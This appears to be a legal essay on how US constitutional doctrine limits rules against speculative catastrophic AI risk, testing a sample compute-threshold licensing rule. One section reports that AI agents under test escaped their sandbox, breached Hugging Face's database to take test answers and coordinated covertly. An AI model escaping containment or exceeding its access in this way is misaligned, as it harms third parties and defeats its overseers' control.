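# Legal limits on regulating speculative catastrophic AI risk

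## The question and the kinds of AI rule it concerns

Legislators, regulators and campaigners now seek to restrict advanced AI models on the ground that one of them might someday cause a catastrophe. *Catastrophic risk* means the chance of mass death or damage on a very large scale, though individual statutes set their own numerical thresholds. The usual target is the *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. These disasters have not happened and may never happen. A regulator of bridges or medicines can cite past collapses or poisonings, but a regulator of future AI models often has only an argument that harm could occur. The legal question is what the government must show to justify a rule based on such an argument, who can review that showing, and what limits apply to the government's power. American courts have produced most of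 the doctrine, while the European Union and the bodies that settle trade disputes have developed the main alternative approach.

### Why lawyers ask for a limiting principle

A *limiting principle* is a rule that fixes where a justification for government power stops applying. The phrase became widely known in March 2012, when the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans carry health insurance. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli defended the requirement as a regulation of interstate commerce, since nearly everyone eventually uses health care. Chief Justice John Roberts could not see where that reasoning ended, and said that once Congress may regulate people because they are in a market, "pretty much all bets are off". Justice Antonin Scalia had already suggested that the next law could require everybody to join an exercise club. Justice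 Samuel Alito then asked Verrilli to state a limiting principle as succinctly as possible.

Verrilli offered two limiting principles, and the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf (2012), in *In Search of Limiting Principles*, thought neither was adequate. The first was that Congress may act where necessary to counteract risks that its own larger scheme creates, which describes a power without limiting it. The second was so specific to health insurance that it amounted to a description of the case. For Dorf, a limiting principle has to identify what Congress cannot regulate as well as what it can, preferably with examples. He had two examples. The Court had already struck down a federal ban on guns near schools and a federal civil remedy for violence against women, and both would remain beyond Congress's power even if the Court upheld the insurance requirement. Three months later, five justices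 rejected the commerce argument, and the requirement survived only as a tax.

Lawyers press the point in the first case because a justification that one court accepts becomes a premise for the next. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, taken from a 2003 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains how this happens. Judges tend to be reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgments, so they may defer to the policy judgments behind earlier decisions even where those decisions do not bind them.

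It is especially hard to limit what officials can justify by citing a risk of human extinction. Suppose they judge a measure by multiplying the size of the harm it addresses by the probability of that harm. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance still counts as eight. Nobody can tell those two chances apart for an event without precedent, so an official who needs a larger number can choose one. The same calculation would support a ban on a model, on the chips that train it, or on the published research behind it. According to Masur's *Probability Thresholds* (2007), the Supreme Court has refused to reason this way when it weighs liberty against security, and instead gives no weight to threats below a minimum probability. Masur defends this threshold because the government, as would-be censor,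 holds more of the information, and because judges, like other lay people, overstate dangers that are very unlikely but vivid.

Courts can require a limit on an agency's power even in a real emergency. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ended an eviction ban that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had imposed to slow the spread of COVID-19. The agency relied on a 1944 statute that lets it take measures it judges necessary against disease, such as fumigation and pest extermination. The majority observed that the government had identified no limit on this power beyond the agency's own finding of necessity, and asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery delivery or free computers for people working from home. It cited a 1952 ruling in which even the belief that a measure would "avert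 a national catastrophe" could not make up for missing authority from Congress. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, replied that the order applied only in counties with high transmission, and that the same statute plainly allows quarantine, which is arguably more intrusive. The majority left Congress free to enact the ban itself.

### Risk and uncertainty

A minimum probability threshold works only if someone can estimate the probability. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people can list the possible outcomes and attach odds to them, from *uncertainty*, where they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the odds. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation under uncertainty, adds bounded uncertainty, where people can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 10%, and ignorance, where even the kind of harm is unknown. The essay uses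 AI as an example and finds no grounded answer to whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. In the sense relevant to law, a *speculative risk* is one whose probability nobody can estimate from a record of past events. The term describes the evidence and does not imply that the danger is imaginary.

Researchers disagree about how much this should trouble a government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, but there is no such record for human extinction by AI. The second is a reliable theory, such as the one astronomers use to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from that of small ones,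 but no comparable theory exists for technical progress and its governance. The third is personal judgment, and judgments diverge widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. A high estimate among the experts was at least 100 times a low one among the forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that a guess about risk is not an adequate explanation.

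The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that governments have long acted on dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change. Tokson also thinks the estimates are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, because one can break the extinction scenario into parts (developers build an AI of superhuman ability, it does not share human goals, and it displaces humanity), find partial precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities. His first argument is stronger, since multiplication does not remove uncertainty. If each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125. But Tokson is right that the lack of a number is no reason for a government to do nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential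 risk may come too late. Since a probability figure is not enough on its own, a court or legislature has to examine the kind of evidence for a claimed danger.

### Three grades of evidence

That evidence falls roughly into three grades. A *demonstrated* hazard has been observed in real systems, a *projected* hazard is inferred from measured trends, and a *conjectural* hazard rests on argument alone. Courts do not use these labels, but the differences between the grades affect most of the legal tests.

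The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a demonstrated hazard. In July 2026 OpenAI, a leading AI developer, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, choosing and carrying out their own sequences of actions on computers, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability. As OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, the agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, adds that agents meant to work separately had shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and calls the episode evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated at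 OpenAI's premises over six days for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signals, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June.

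The incident is firm evidence for the fairly narrow claim that agents being tested with lowered safeguards can break into another company's systems unprompted. The agents took test answers and a limited amount of private data. A government can cite the break-in as a direct observation to support a rule on containing agents, but to support a rule against human extinction, it would need an argument in which the break-in is one of several premises.

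The risk that AI will help people make biological weapons is partly a projection. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in 2024 about "algorithmic black swans" (extreme events that are hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards), notes that tools for automating drug discovery can be repurposed to design chemical weapons, so existing systems provide some evidence that scientific software can be misused. A more speculative claim is that a general-purpose model could guide an untrained person all the way to a working pathogen. Testers can measure what a model knows and how quickly its scores rise, but they cannot stage the attack, so anyone making this claim has to infer the last steps.

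Permanent loss of human control over AI is largely conjectural. The argument is that developers will build systems more capable than people, that some of these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will then be unable to correct them or switch them off. The Hugging Face agents provide some support for the second step, since they pursued a test result by means nobody had approved. Yet staff at both companies detected and stopped them, and nobody has observed a system that people could not stop. Advocates do not always separate this conjecture from documented harms. Swenson (2026), in the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes a November 2026 suit in which four nonprofit groups ask a California court to halt new models from five companies. In their complaint, the groups cite documented cyberattacks alongside a warning that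 humanity could permanently lose control.

Hazards change grade as evidence arrives. Before July 2026, the case that AI agents could break into well-defended companies rested mainly on trends in tests, such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute. After the break-in, OpenAI wrote that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Fears can also fade. *‘We simply do not know’* points out that writers once treated nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for worst-case precaution, and both examples now look badly out of date. Such changes give a government some reason to wait and learn, but waiting has its own risks, which no one can calculate without the information the government lacks. Timing is even harder to judge for AI because, as Kolt stresses, new abilities can appear suddenly as developers enlarge a model or train it for longer. A hazard might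 therefore pass from conjecture to demonstration with little measured trend in between.

### Four kinds of rule

How much a rule restricts developers matters more when the evidence of danger is weaker. A *disclosure* rule lets developers build and release what they like, provided they report their safety plans, test results or accidents. Recent state statutes on frontier models rely heavily on disclosure. A rule of *required safeguards* also makes developers take precautions, for example by testing for specified abilities or protecting the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) from theft. California's SB 1047, which Tokson welcomed as a small step and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required such safeguards.

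*Licensing before release* bars a developer from proceeding until an official agrees. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and draw on three American precedents. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from laboratory work through trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor and permission to run it. An AI developer could likewise need a licence before training a model, publishing its weights, or selling access to it through its own servers. Mark and Scher observe that Americans have usually regulated after a disaster and argue that with AI this may be too late. The aviation agency, for example, was created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

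A *ban or pause* prohibits an activity, permanently or temporarily. The California suit seeks one from a judge, and an export-control order of June 2026 forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. A licence requirement is also a ban in practice if no applicant can meet its conditions.

### The legal background

American courts can review any of these rules under the Constitution. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and scholars disagree about whether restricting an AI model does that. Kogan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, argues that much of what the models produce is protected speech, so fear of extinction gives regulators little basis to act. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that these outputs fall into categories that receive less protection.

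The classification determines the level of scrutiny, which is how strictly judges examine a law. Under *strict scrutiny*, which usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the usual test for laws that burden speech without regard to its content, the law must further an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed. Courts apply only *rational-basis review* to a safety rule that touches neither speech nor another specially protected right. This test requires a reasonable link to a legitimate aim, and nearly every safety rule passes it.

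A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. People affected by its rules can usually ask a court to decide whether it stayed within those powers and gave adequate reasons, a process called *judicial review*. Judges do not have to settle the science themselves to do this. In *Uncertain Risks*, Johnson (2021) considers an experiment whose danger depends on the very facts it is meant to uncover, and proposes that courts conduct a "qualitative meta-analysis", a second-order examination that does not require them to resolve the physics.

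The *burden of proof* determines which side must prove its case and loses if it cannot. The government carries the burden under strict and intermediate scrutiny, the challenger carries it under rational-basis review, and the applicant often carries it under a licensing statute. When a risk is speculative, the regulator and the developer may both be unable to prove much, so who carries the burden can decide the result.

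### A sample rule

One imagined licensing rule brings these difficulties together, and each later section tests it:

> An agency may bar the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the developer shows that the model poses no unacceptable catastrophic risk.

The operations are the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 39 days. This kind of legal trigger is called a *compute threshold*. It lets developers know in advance whether the law covers them. However, it measures the computation used to train a model, and a very large model may be harmless while a smaller one is dangerous.

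The rest of the wording is deliberately loose. "Release" might mean publishing the weights or selling access. "May" lets the agency act against one developer and not another. The developer must show the absence of a risk, to a standard the rule does not state, and that risk could be demonstrated, projected or purely conjectural. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" and no time limit on the bar on release.

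The rule fails Dorf's test because the agency could refuse any model above the threshold, however well its developer had tested it. The agency's lawyer would face the question that the government could not answer about evictions. There is still a reasonable case for drafting the rule this way. If dangerous abilities appear without warning, as Kolt expects, legislators cannot list them beforehand, and Mark and Scher think an AI licensing scheme would need more flexibility and speed than earlier ones had.

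## When an AI rule restricts speech, and what proof of future harm it then needs

A developer who could not release a model under the sample rule might sue, claiming that the agency had violated its freedom of speech. Judges would have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech at all, which is the question of *coverage*, and if it does, how much evidence of harm the government needs. Coverage largely determines how much evidence is required. If the rule does not restrict speech, judges apply rational-basis review. In *FCC v. Beach Communications*, a 1993 cable television case, the Supreme Court held that a law can survive this review on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A law that rests on such speculation usually fails under strict scrutiny, which judges may apply if the rule does restrict speech.

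### Source code

The claim that software is speech dates to a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its *source code*, the form of a program that people write and read. A compiler translates source code into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition and told Bernstein he needed an export licence for it.

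In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein, finding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can run a computer without informing anyone. The majority rejected any theory on which "one drop" of functionality would cancel constitutional protection, and pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands too. They expressed no opinion on object code, because Bernstein's program, Snuffle, did not involve any. Snuffle was also an easy case in one respect, because it filled fewer than four printed pages and lacked a component that it needed to encrypt anything, so it could only explain a method.

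The decision has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

Two other appeals courts did leave binding precedents. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a course website. The export rules let him print the code in a book without a licence, but he needed one to publish it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's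 reasons for a restriction, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally. The courts in the two binding cases did not strike down any restriction on code. Developers can challenge such restrictions under the First Amendment because code can be speech, but the government can still win.

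### Model weights

A frontier model includes some ordinary source code, but its value lies in its weights, which no programmer wrote. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the encryption cases therefore do not cover weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow a small model's source code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing by reading its weights. Engineers use weights to run the model on a computer, and hardly ever to communicate with each other.

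Rozenshtein borrows a reply to *Junger* from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make either one speech. If an object counted as speech whenever it conveyed information about itself, the First Amendment would cover everything. Rozenshtein allows some exceptions, such as when a person publishes model weights to protest regulation, or when a restriction on weights would stop people from using a model at all. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that weights fail the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct, since nobody designs them to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at them would understand one.

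Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion by classifying the parts of an AI system differently. The algorithms are instructions, which courts have usually let governments regulate under intermediate scrutiny. A language model's weights are data that encode an enormous body of human writing that the developer selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media content moderation, a majority of the justices wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis argues that a language model is such a compilation. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and Chinese officials audit training data because it shapes the ideas a model expresses.

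Paradis is more persuasive on whether model weights can be protected speech even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and the music on it is fully protected. Unreadability is also a poor basis for a constitutional rule, because researchers are trying to make weights intelligible and might succeed. But the comparison with a disc is limited, because a disc plays back a song somebody recorded, while a model produces sentences no one chose. Paradis also admits that training abstracts its source material far more than ordinary encoding does.

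Even if a court accepts the comparison with a compilation, it may not apply strict scrutiny. Cable companies also choose what to carry, yet in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law that overrode some of those choices, because the law did not depend on what the channels said. A compute threshold does not depend on the ideas expressed either, so *Turner* suggests that such a limit, taken alone, would face intermediate scrutiny. Paradis, however, compares a limit on a model's size to a limit on the colours in an image, and thinks both would need strict scrutiny.

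### Outputs and the people who read them

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access through its own servers, as most leading companies do. A rule that blocks such sales prevents the public from receiving the model's outputs, so a court has to decide whether the outputs are speech and, if so, whose speech they are.

Salib contends that AI outputs are nobody's speech. The AI itself has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to say almost anything, including things the developer has never considered or would reject, and in that respect is like the parent of a child who can talk. The user asks a question to get something other than their own thoughts. A corporation has speech rights only to protect the people who act through it, so it cannot claim an output that none of those people expressed. Salib still considers the First Amendment relevant, because people listen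 to outputs or use them as tools to write, and courts protect listening and tools for speech, though less strictly than speech itself. Mark and Scher also treat model text as a protected tool.

Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that the ordinary rules apply in full. Developers choose training data and adjust a model's answers, which gives them a claim like that of a newspaper publisher who hires reporters and sets an editorial line. Volokh acknowledges that in *Moody*, four justices expressed doubts about a related claim. Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made any expressive choice, and Justice Alito, joined by two other justices, asked a similar question about decisions that even the programmers do not understand.

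Volokh thinks the stronger ground is users' right to receive information, which does not depend on the speaker's rights. Readers have an interest in Aristotle even though the dead have no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) relies on the same right and also on the developer's editorial control. It describes the alarm about AI as the latest in a long line of panics over new media.

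Both camps would strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticise the government, but they disagree about a law that forbids a model to explain how to culture a pathogen. On Volokh's account, this second law is a content-based restriction that must survive strict scrutiny, unless the output falls within an established exception such as defamation. On Salib's account, a less demanding test applies because no protected speaker is involved. The precedents on listeners' rights partly support each view. *Lamont* was a clear victory for readers. But in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa, and the Court required only a legitimate and honest reason for the refusal. *Mandel* gives Salib a precedent for weak protection of listeners, but it was an immigration case, where the government has unusual latitude,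 and it does not show that the government has the same latitude over AI.

Trial judges have begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her order does not bind other judges. In 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called for test cases.

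Kogan calls regulators' focus on human extinction "minimally actionable" and argues that advanced AI is unlikely to pose enough risk to override the Constitution. Kogan made this partly empirical claim in March 2025, and the evidence on some hazards has since changed. Whether Kogan is right therefore depends on what kind of proof of future harm courts accept.

### How courts have treated predicted harm

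The law challenged in *Turner* required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Congress passed it in 1992 because it predicted that the companies would otherwise drop many stations, which would then decline or close. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its measure will relieve them "in a direct and material way". The Sixth Circuit repeated both requirements in *Junger*, so they are a likely standard for rules on software.

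A harm can be real in this sense even if it has not happened yet. The Supreme Court returned the case for more evidence, and after another 18 months of fact-finding, five justices upheld the law in 1997. They asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence about how cable companies behaved and what happened to stations they dropped, not whether its predictions were correct. In terms of the three grades of evidence, a projected hazard can satisfy *Turner* if the government can produce the measurements and explain the inference, but a hazard that rests on argument alone appears to fail.

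When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government needs stronger proof of harm. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors and defended the ban with psychological studies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and found the studies inadequate. They showed at most a correlation between violent games and small increases in aggressive feelings, and the state's main researcher had found similar effects from cartoons. California asked for the deference that Congress had received in *Turner*, but Justice Scalia wrote that this deference applied to laws that do not depend on content. Under strict scrutiny, the state had to identify an actual problem and show a direct causal link. Because it bore the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof was not enough.

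Under *Brown*, the government bears the burden of proof, so it loses if neither side can prove whether AI will enable a catastrophe. Evidence about AI models is better than the evidence in *Brown* in one respect, because testers can directly check the dangerous instructions a model gives. They cannot directly check whether anyone could use those instructions to kill people.

A year before *Brown*, the Court had accepted much weaker proof in a national-security case. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations, including training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group, to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that the law regulated conduct. The Court disagreed because the plaintiffs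 wanted to speak, and whether the law allowed it depended on what they said. Six justices still upheld the law as applied to these plaintiffs, accepting the judgment of Congress and the State Department that peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government need not connect every piece of the puzzle before a court gives weight to its conclusions. Justice Breyer, dissenting, found no adequate evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to terrorism.

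*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) went further in one way, because the feared harm was something China might do with data. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law without dissent. It did not matter to them that China might not yet have used its influence over the company to obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users. They found the government's prediction a reasonable inference, since Chinese law could oblige the company to cooperate and China had a long record of collecting data on Americans. The Court relied only on the public record, although the government had filed classified evidence.

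Judges have reasons to defer to predictions of this kind. The executive branch collects intelligence that courts lack, and a hostile government hides its plans, so there may be no direct proof until an attack happens. The Constitution also gives responsibility for foreign affairs and defence mainly to Congress and the president.

These reasons apply to some AI risks much better than to others. If officials say that a foreign army wants a model's weights, they are making the kind of judgment the Court accepted in *TikTok*. If they say that a model might escape human control, there is no foreign adversary whose intentions they understand better than a judge does. Developers also hold most of the evidence, because they run the tests and keep the monitoring records. The agency can still obtain that evidence and learn to interpret it, but until then a court has little expertise to defer to. Government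 lawyers will have a strong incentive to describe any catastrophic risk as a matter of national security. If judges accepted that label without asking which foreign or military judgment supports it, the deference in *Holder* and *TikTok* would have no clear boundary.

The restrictions in both cases were limited. The law in *Holder* covered only speech coordinated with designated foreign groups, and people remained free to say anything independently, even to praise those groups. In *TikTok*, a sale would have let the app continue with the same content. An agency that blocked an American developer from releasing a model to anyone would be asking for the same deference for a much broader restriction.

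### Rules that compel disclosure

The First Amendment also limits rules that compel speech, including rules that require AI developers to make disclosures. The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

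*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, shows how easily a rule can fall outside that category. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. A second notice required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the requirement also failed, because a required disclosure must remedy a harm that is more than hypothetical and California had not shown that anyone was confused.

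The closest parallel to AI risk reporting comes from climate law. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California disclosure statutes, the first of their kind according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated reports of emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy as commercial speech because such reports are factual and relevant to investors. They applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether the easier *Zauderer* test might apply. The requirement probably passes intermediate scrutiny, in part because the state produced studies in which mandatory reporting had reduced emissions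 by about 7% to 8%.

The other statute requires companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the judges applied strict scrutiny to it. A company would have to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should influence its business. The panel saw this as compelled opinion on a politically contested subject and held that the entire statute was probably unconstitutional. A requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails too, because companies would have to rely on estimates and other people's data. These rulings are preliminary and could change on further review.

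Under the decision, a state could fairly safely require an AI developer to report how much computation it used, which tests it ran, and which accidents occurred. A duty to estimate the chance that a developer's model will cause a catastrophe looks much more like the climate-risk report. California's frontier-model statute, SB 53, involves both kinds of reporting. The state could reasonably reply that an AI developer assesses its own product, whereas the climate reports concerned events in the outside world, and that the judges themselves compared emissions figures to product warnings. That argument is strongest for a measured ability, such as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge. It is weak for a prediction about permanent loss of human control, on which experts disagree by factors of a hundred.

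Applying strict scrutiny, the panel also listed direct regulation of emissions as a way to cut them that would burden speech less. By that logic, a state could more easily defend requiring developers to take safety precautions than requiring them to write about speculative dangers, even though the precautions restrict them more. This reasoning holds only if the precautions regulate conduct rather than speech, which depends on the disputed question of whether model weights and outputs are speech.

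A pending case may settle which test applies to AI disclosures. California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a federal judge refused to block the law while the suit continues. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse that refusal, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the court that transparency is "an important governmental interest", a phrase from the intermediate scrutiny test.

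AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophe, and a summary of past training data requires no forecast. Under the reasoning in *Sanchez*, such a summary resembles the emissions figures more than the risk reports. If xAI won anyway, states would find it much harder to defend mandatory reports on future dangers. They would still have to defend those reports separately if California won.

### The sample rule at each level of scrutiny

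If a court accepts that neither weights nor outputs are protected and that users have no separate claim, the sample rule faces rational-basis review and almost certainly passes. Legislators could assume that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable and that more capable models might be more dangerous. They would not need test results, and a conjecture about human extinction would support the rule as well as the Hugging Face break-in would. The First Amendment sets no limit at this level of review, so any limit has to come from the statute or from other parts of the law.

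Preventing mass death is an important interest, but intermediate scrutiny also requires the agency to match its evidence to its remedy. The break-in happened during a test, and a ban on release would not contain a model that is still being tested. To use the incident under *Turner*, the agency would have to show that released agents, with their usual safeguards, are likely to do similar things. The agency has a more direct argument about biological weapons, because keeping a model from the public also keeps it from would-be attackers. It would need test results showing how much more the model helps an untrained person than a search engine or an older model does, and a reasoned account of the steps that nobody can test. Permanent loss of control would be the hardest danger to prove because it is largely conjectural.

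To survive intermediate scrutiny, the rule must also avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts applying this test tolerate some mismatch between the models a rule covers and the dangerous ones, so they might accept the compute threshold as a way to select models for closer examination. They would have more trouble accepting a ban that lasts until the developer proves there is no "unacceptable" risk. Salib, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield argue in Lawfare that ordinary safety rules should survive intermediate scrutiny, but they concede that a state would fail it by rejecting every safety certificate unread or by setting a standard it knew no one could meet. The sample rule does not require the state to do either, but its wording does not rule them out.

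The result also depends on what "release" means. If the agency blocks only publication of the weights, most people can still use the model through the developer's servers, so the burden on listeners is modest. If it also blocks access through those servers, they lose the model entirely. Rozenshtein denies that weights are speech but compares this situation to a ban on selling a video game, which would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not itself protected.

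Strict scrutiny is likely if the agency refuses a model because of what it might tell people. The government would reply that it is regulating a dangerous capability, not ideas. That reply is convincing when a model sends commands that break into a computer, because the harm occurs without anyone reading them, much as the program in *Corley* unlocked a disc. It is less convincing when the model explains a laboratory procedure to a person, because the danger then depends on the content of the explanation, as the legality of the plaintiffs' teaching did in *Holder*. Courts might therefore apply different levels of scrutiny to restrictions on the same model's hacking and on its explanations of biology.

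The sample rule as written would probably fail the strict test, because it makes the developer bear the risk of uncertainty that *Brown* assigns to the government. The agency would also have to explain why it could not achieve its aim by requiring the model to refuse certain requests, checking the identity of users in sensitive fields, or allowing access through servers while withholding the weights. The agency's refusal to allow one particular model could still survive if tests showed that the model gave untrained people reliable help with a pathogen and that its safeguards did not hold. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at language models, notes that laws have sometimes survived it where national security was at stake. The agency would then win on the evidence about that model, but that would not give it authority over the next model above the threshold.

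## Prior restraint and licences to release a model

An agency applying the sample rule would face another objection even if it had good evidence of danger, because the rule stops a release before it has harmed anyone. A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it occurs. American courts judge prior restraints more harshly than laws that punish the same expression afterwards.

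U.S. law's preference for punishing unlawful speech after publication over blocking it in advance comes from England, where printers once needed a licence to publish. After Parliament gave up licensing, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that a free press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish, but a person who published something unlawful "must take the consequence of his own temerity". The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this passage in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), its first major decision on the subject.

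The preference also has practical reasons behind it. A prosecutor has to pick a case and prove it in court, usually after the public has seen the words, whereas a censor examines everything and can block a work by delaying a decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court added that a censor's "business is to censor", so a censor may well care less than a judge about free expression. The Court had some evidence for this, since Maryland's highest court had overturned the state film board in every reported appeal.

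Blackstone's distinction between prior restraint and later punishment assumes that later punishment is a workable alternative. It usually is for libel, because the victim can win damages and reply to the accusation. It may not be for model weights, because developers lose control of them once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No fine can bring the copies back. A developer that sells access through its own servers can still switch the model off, so the case for acting only after release is much stronger there.

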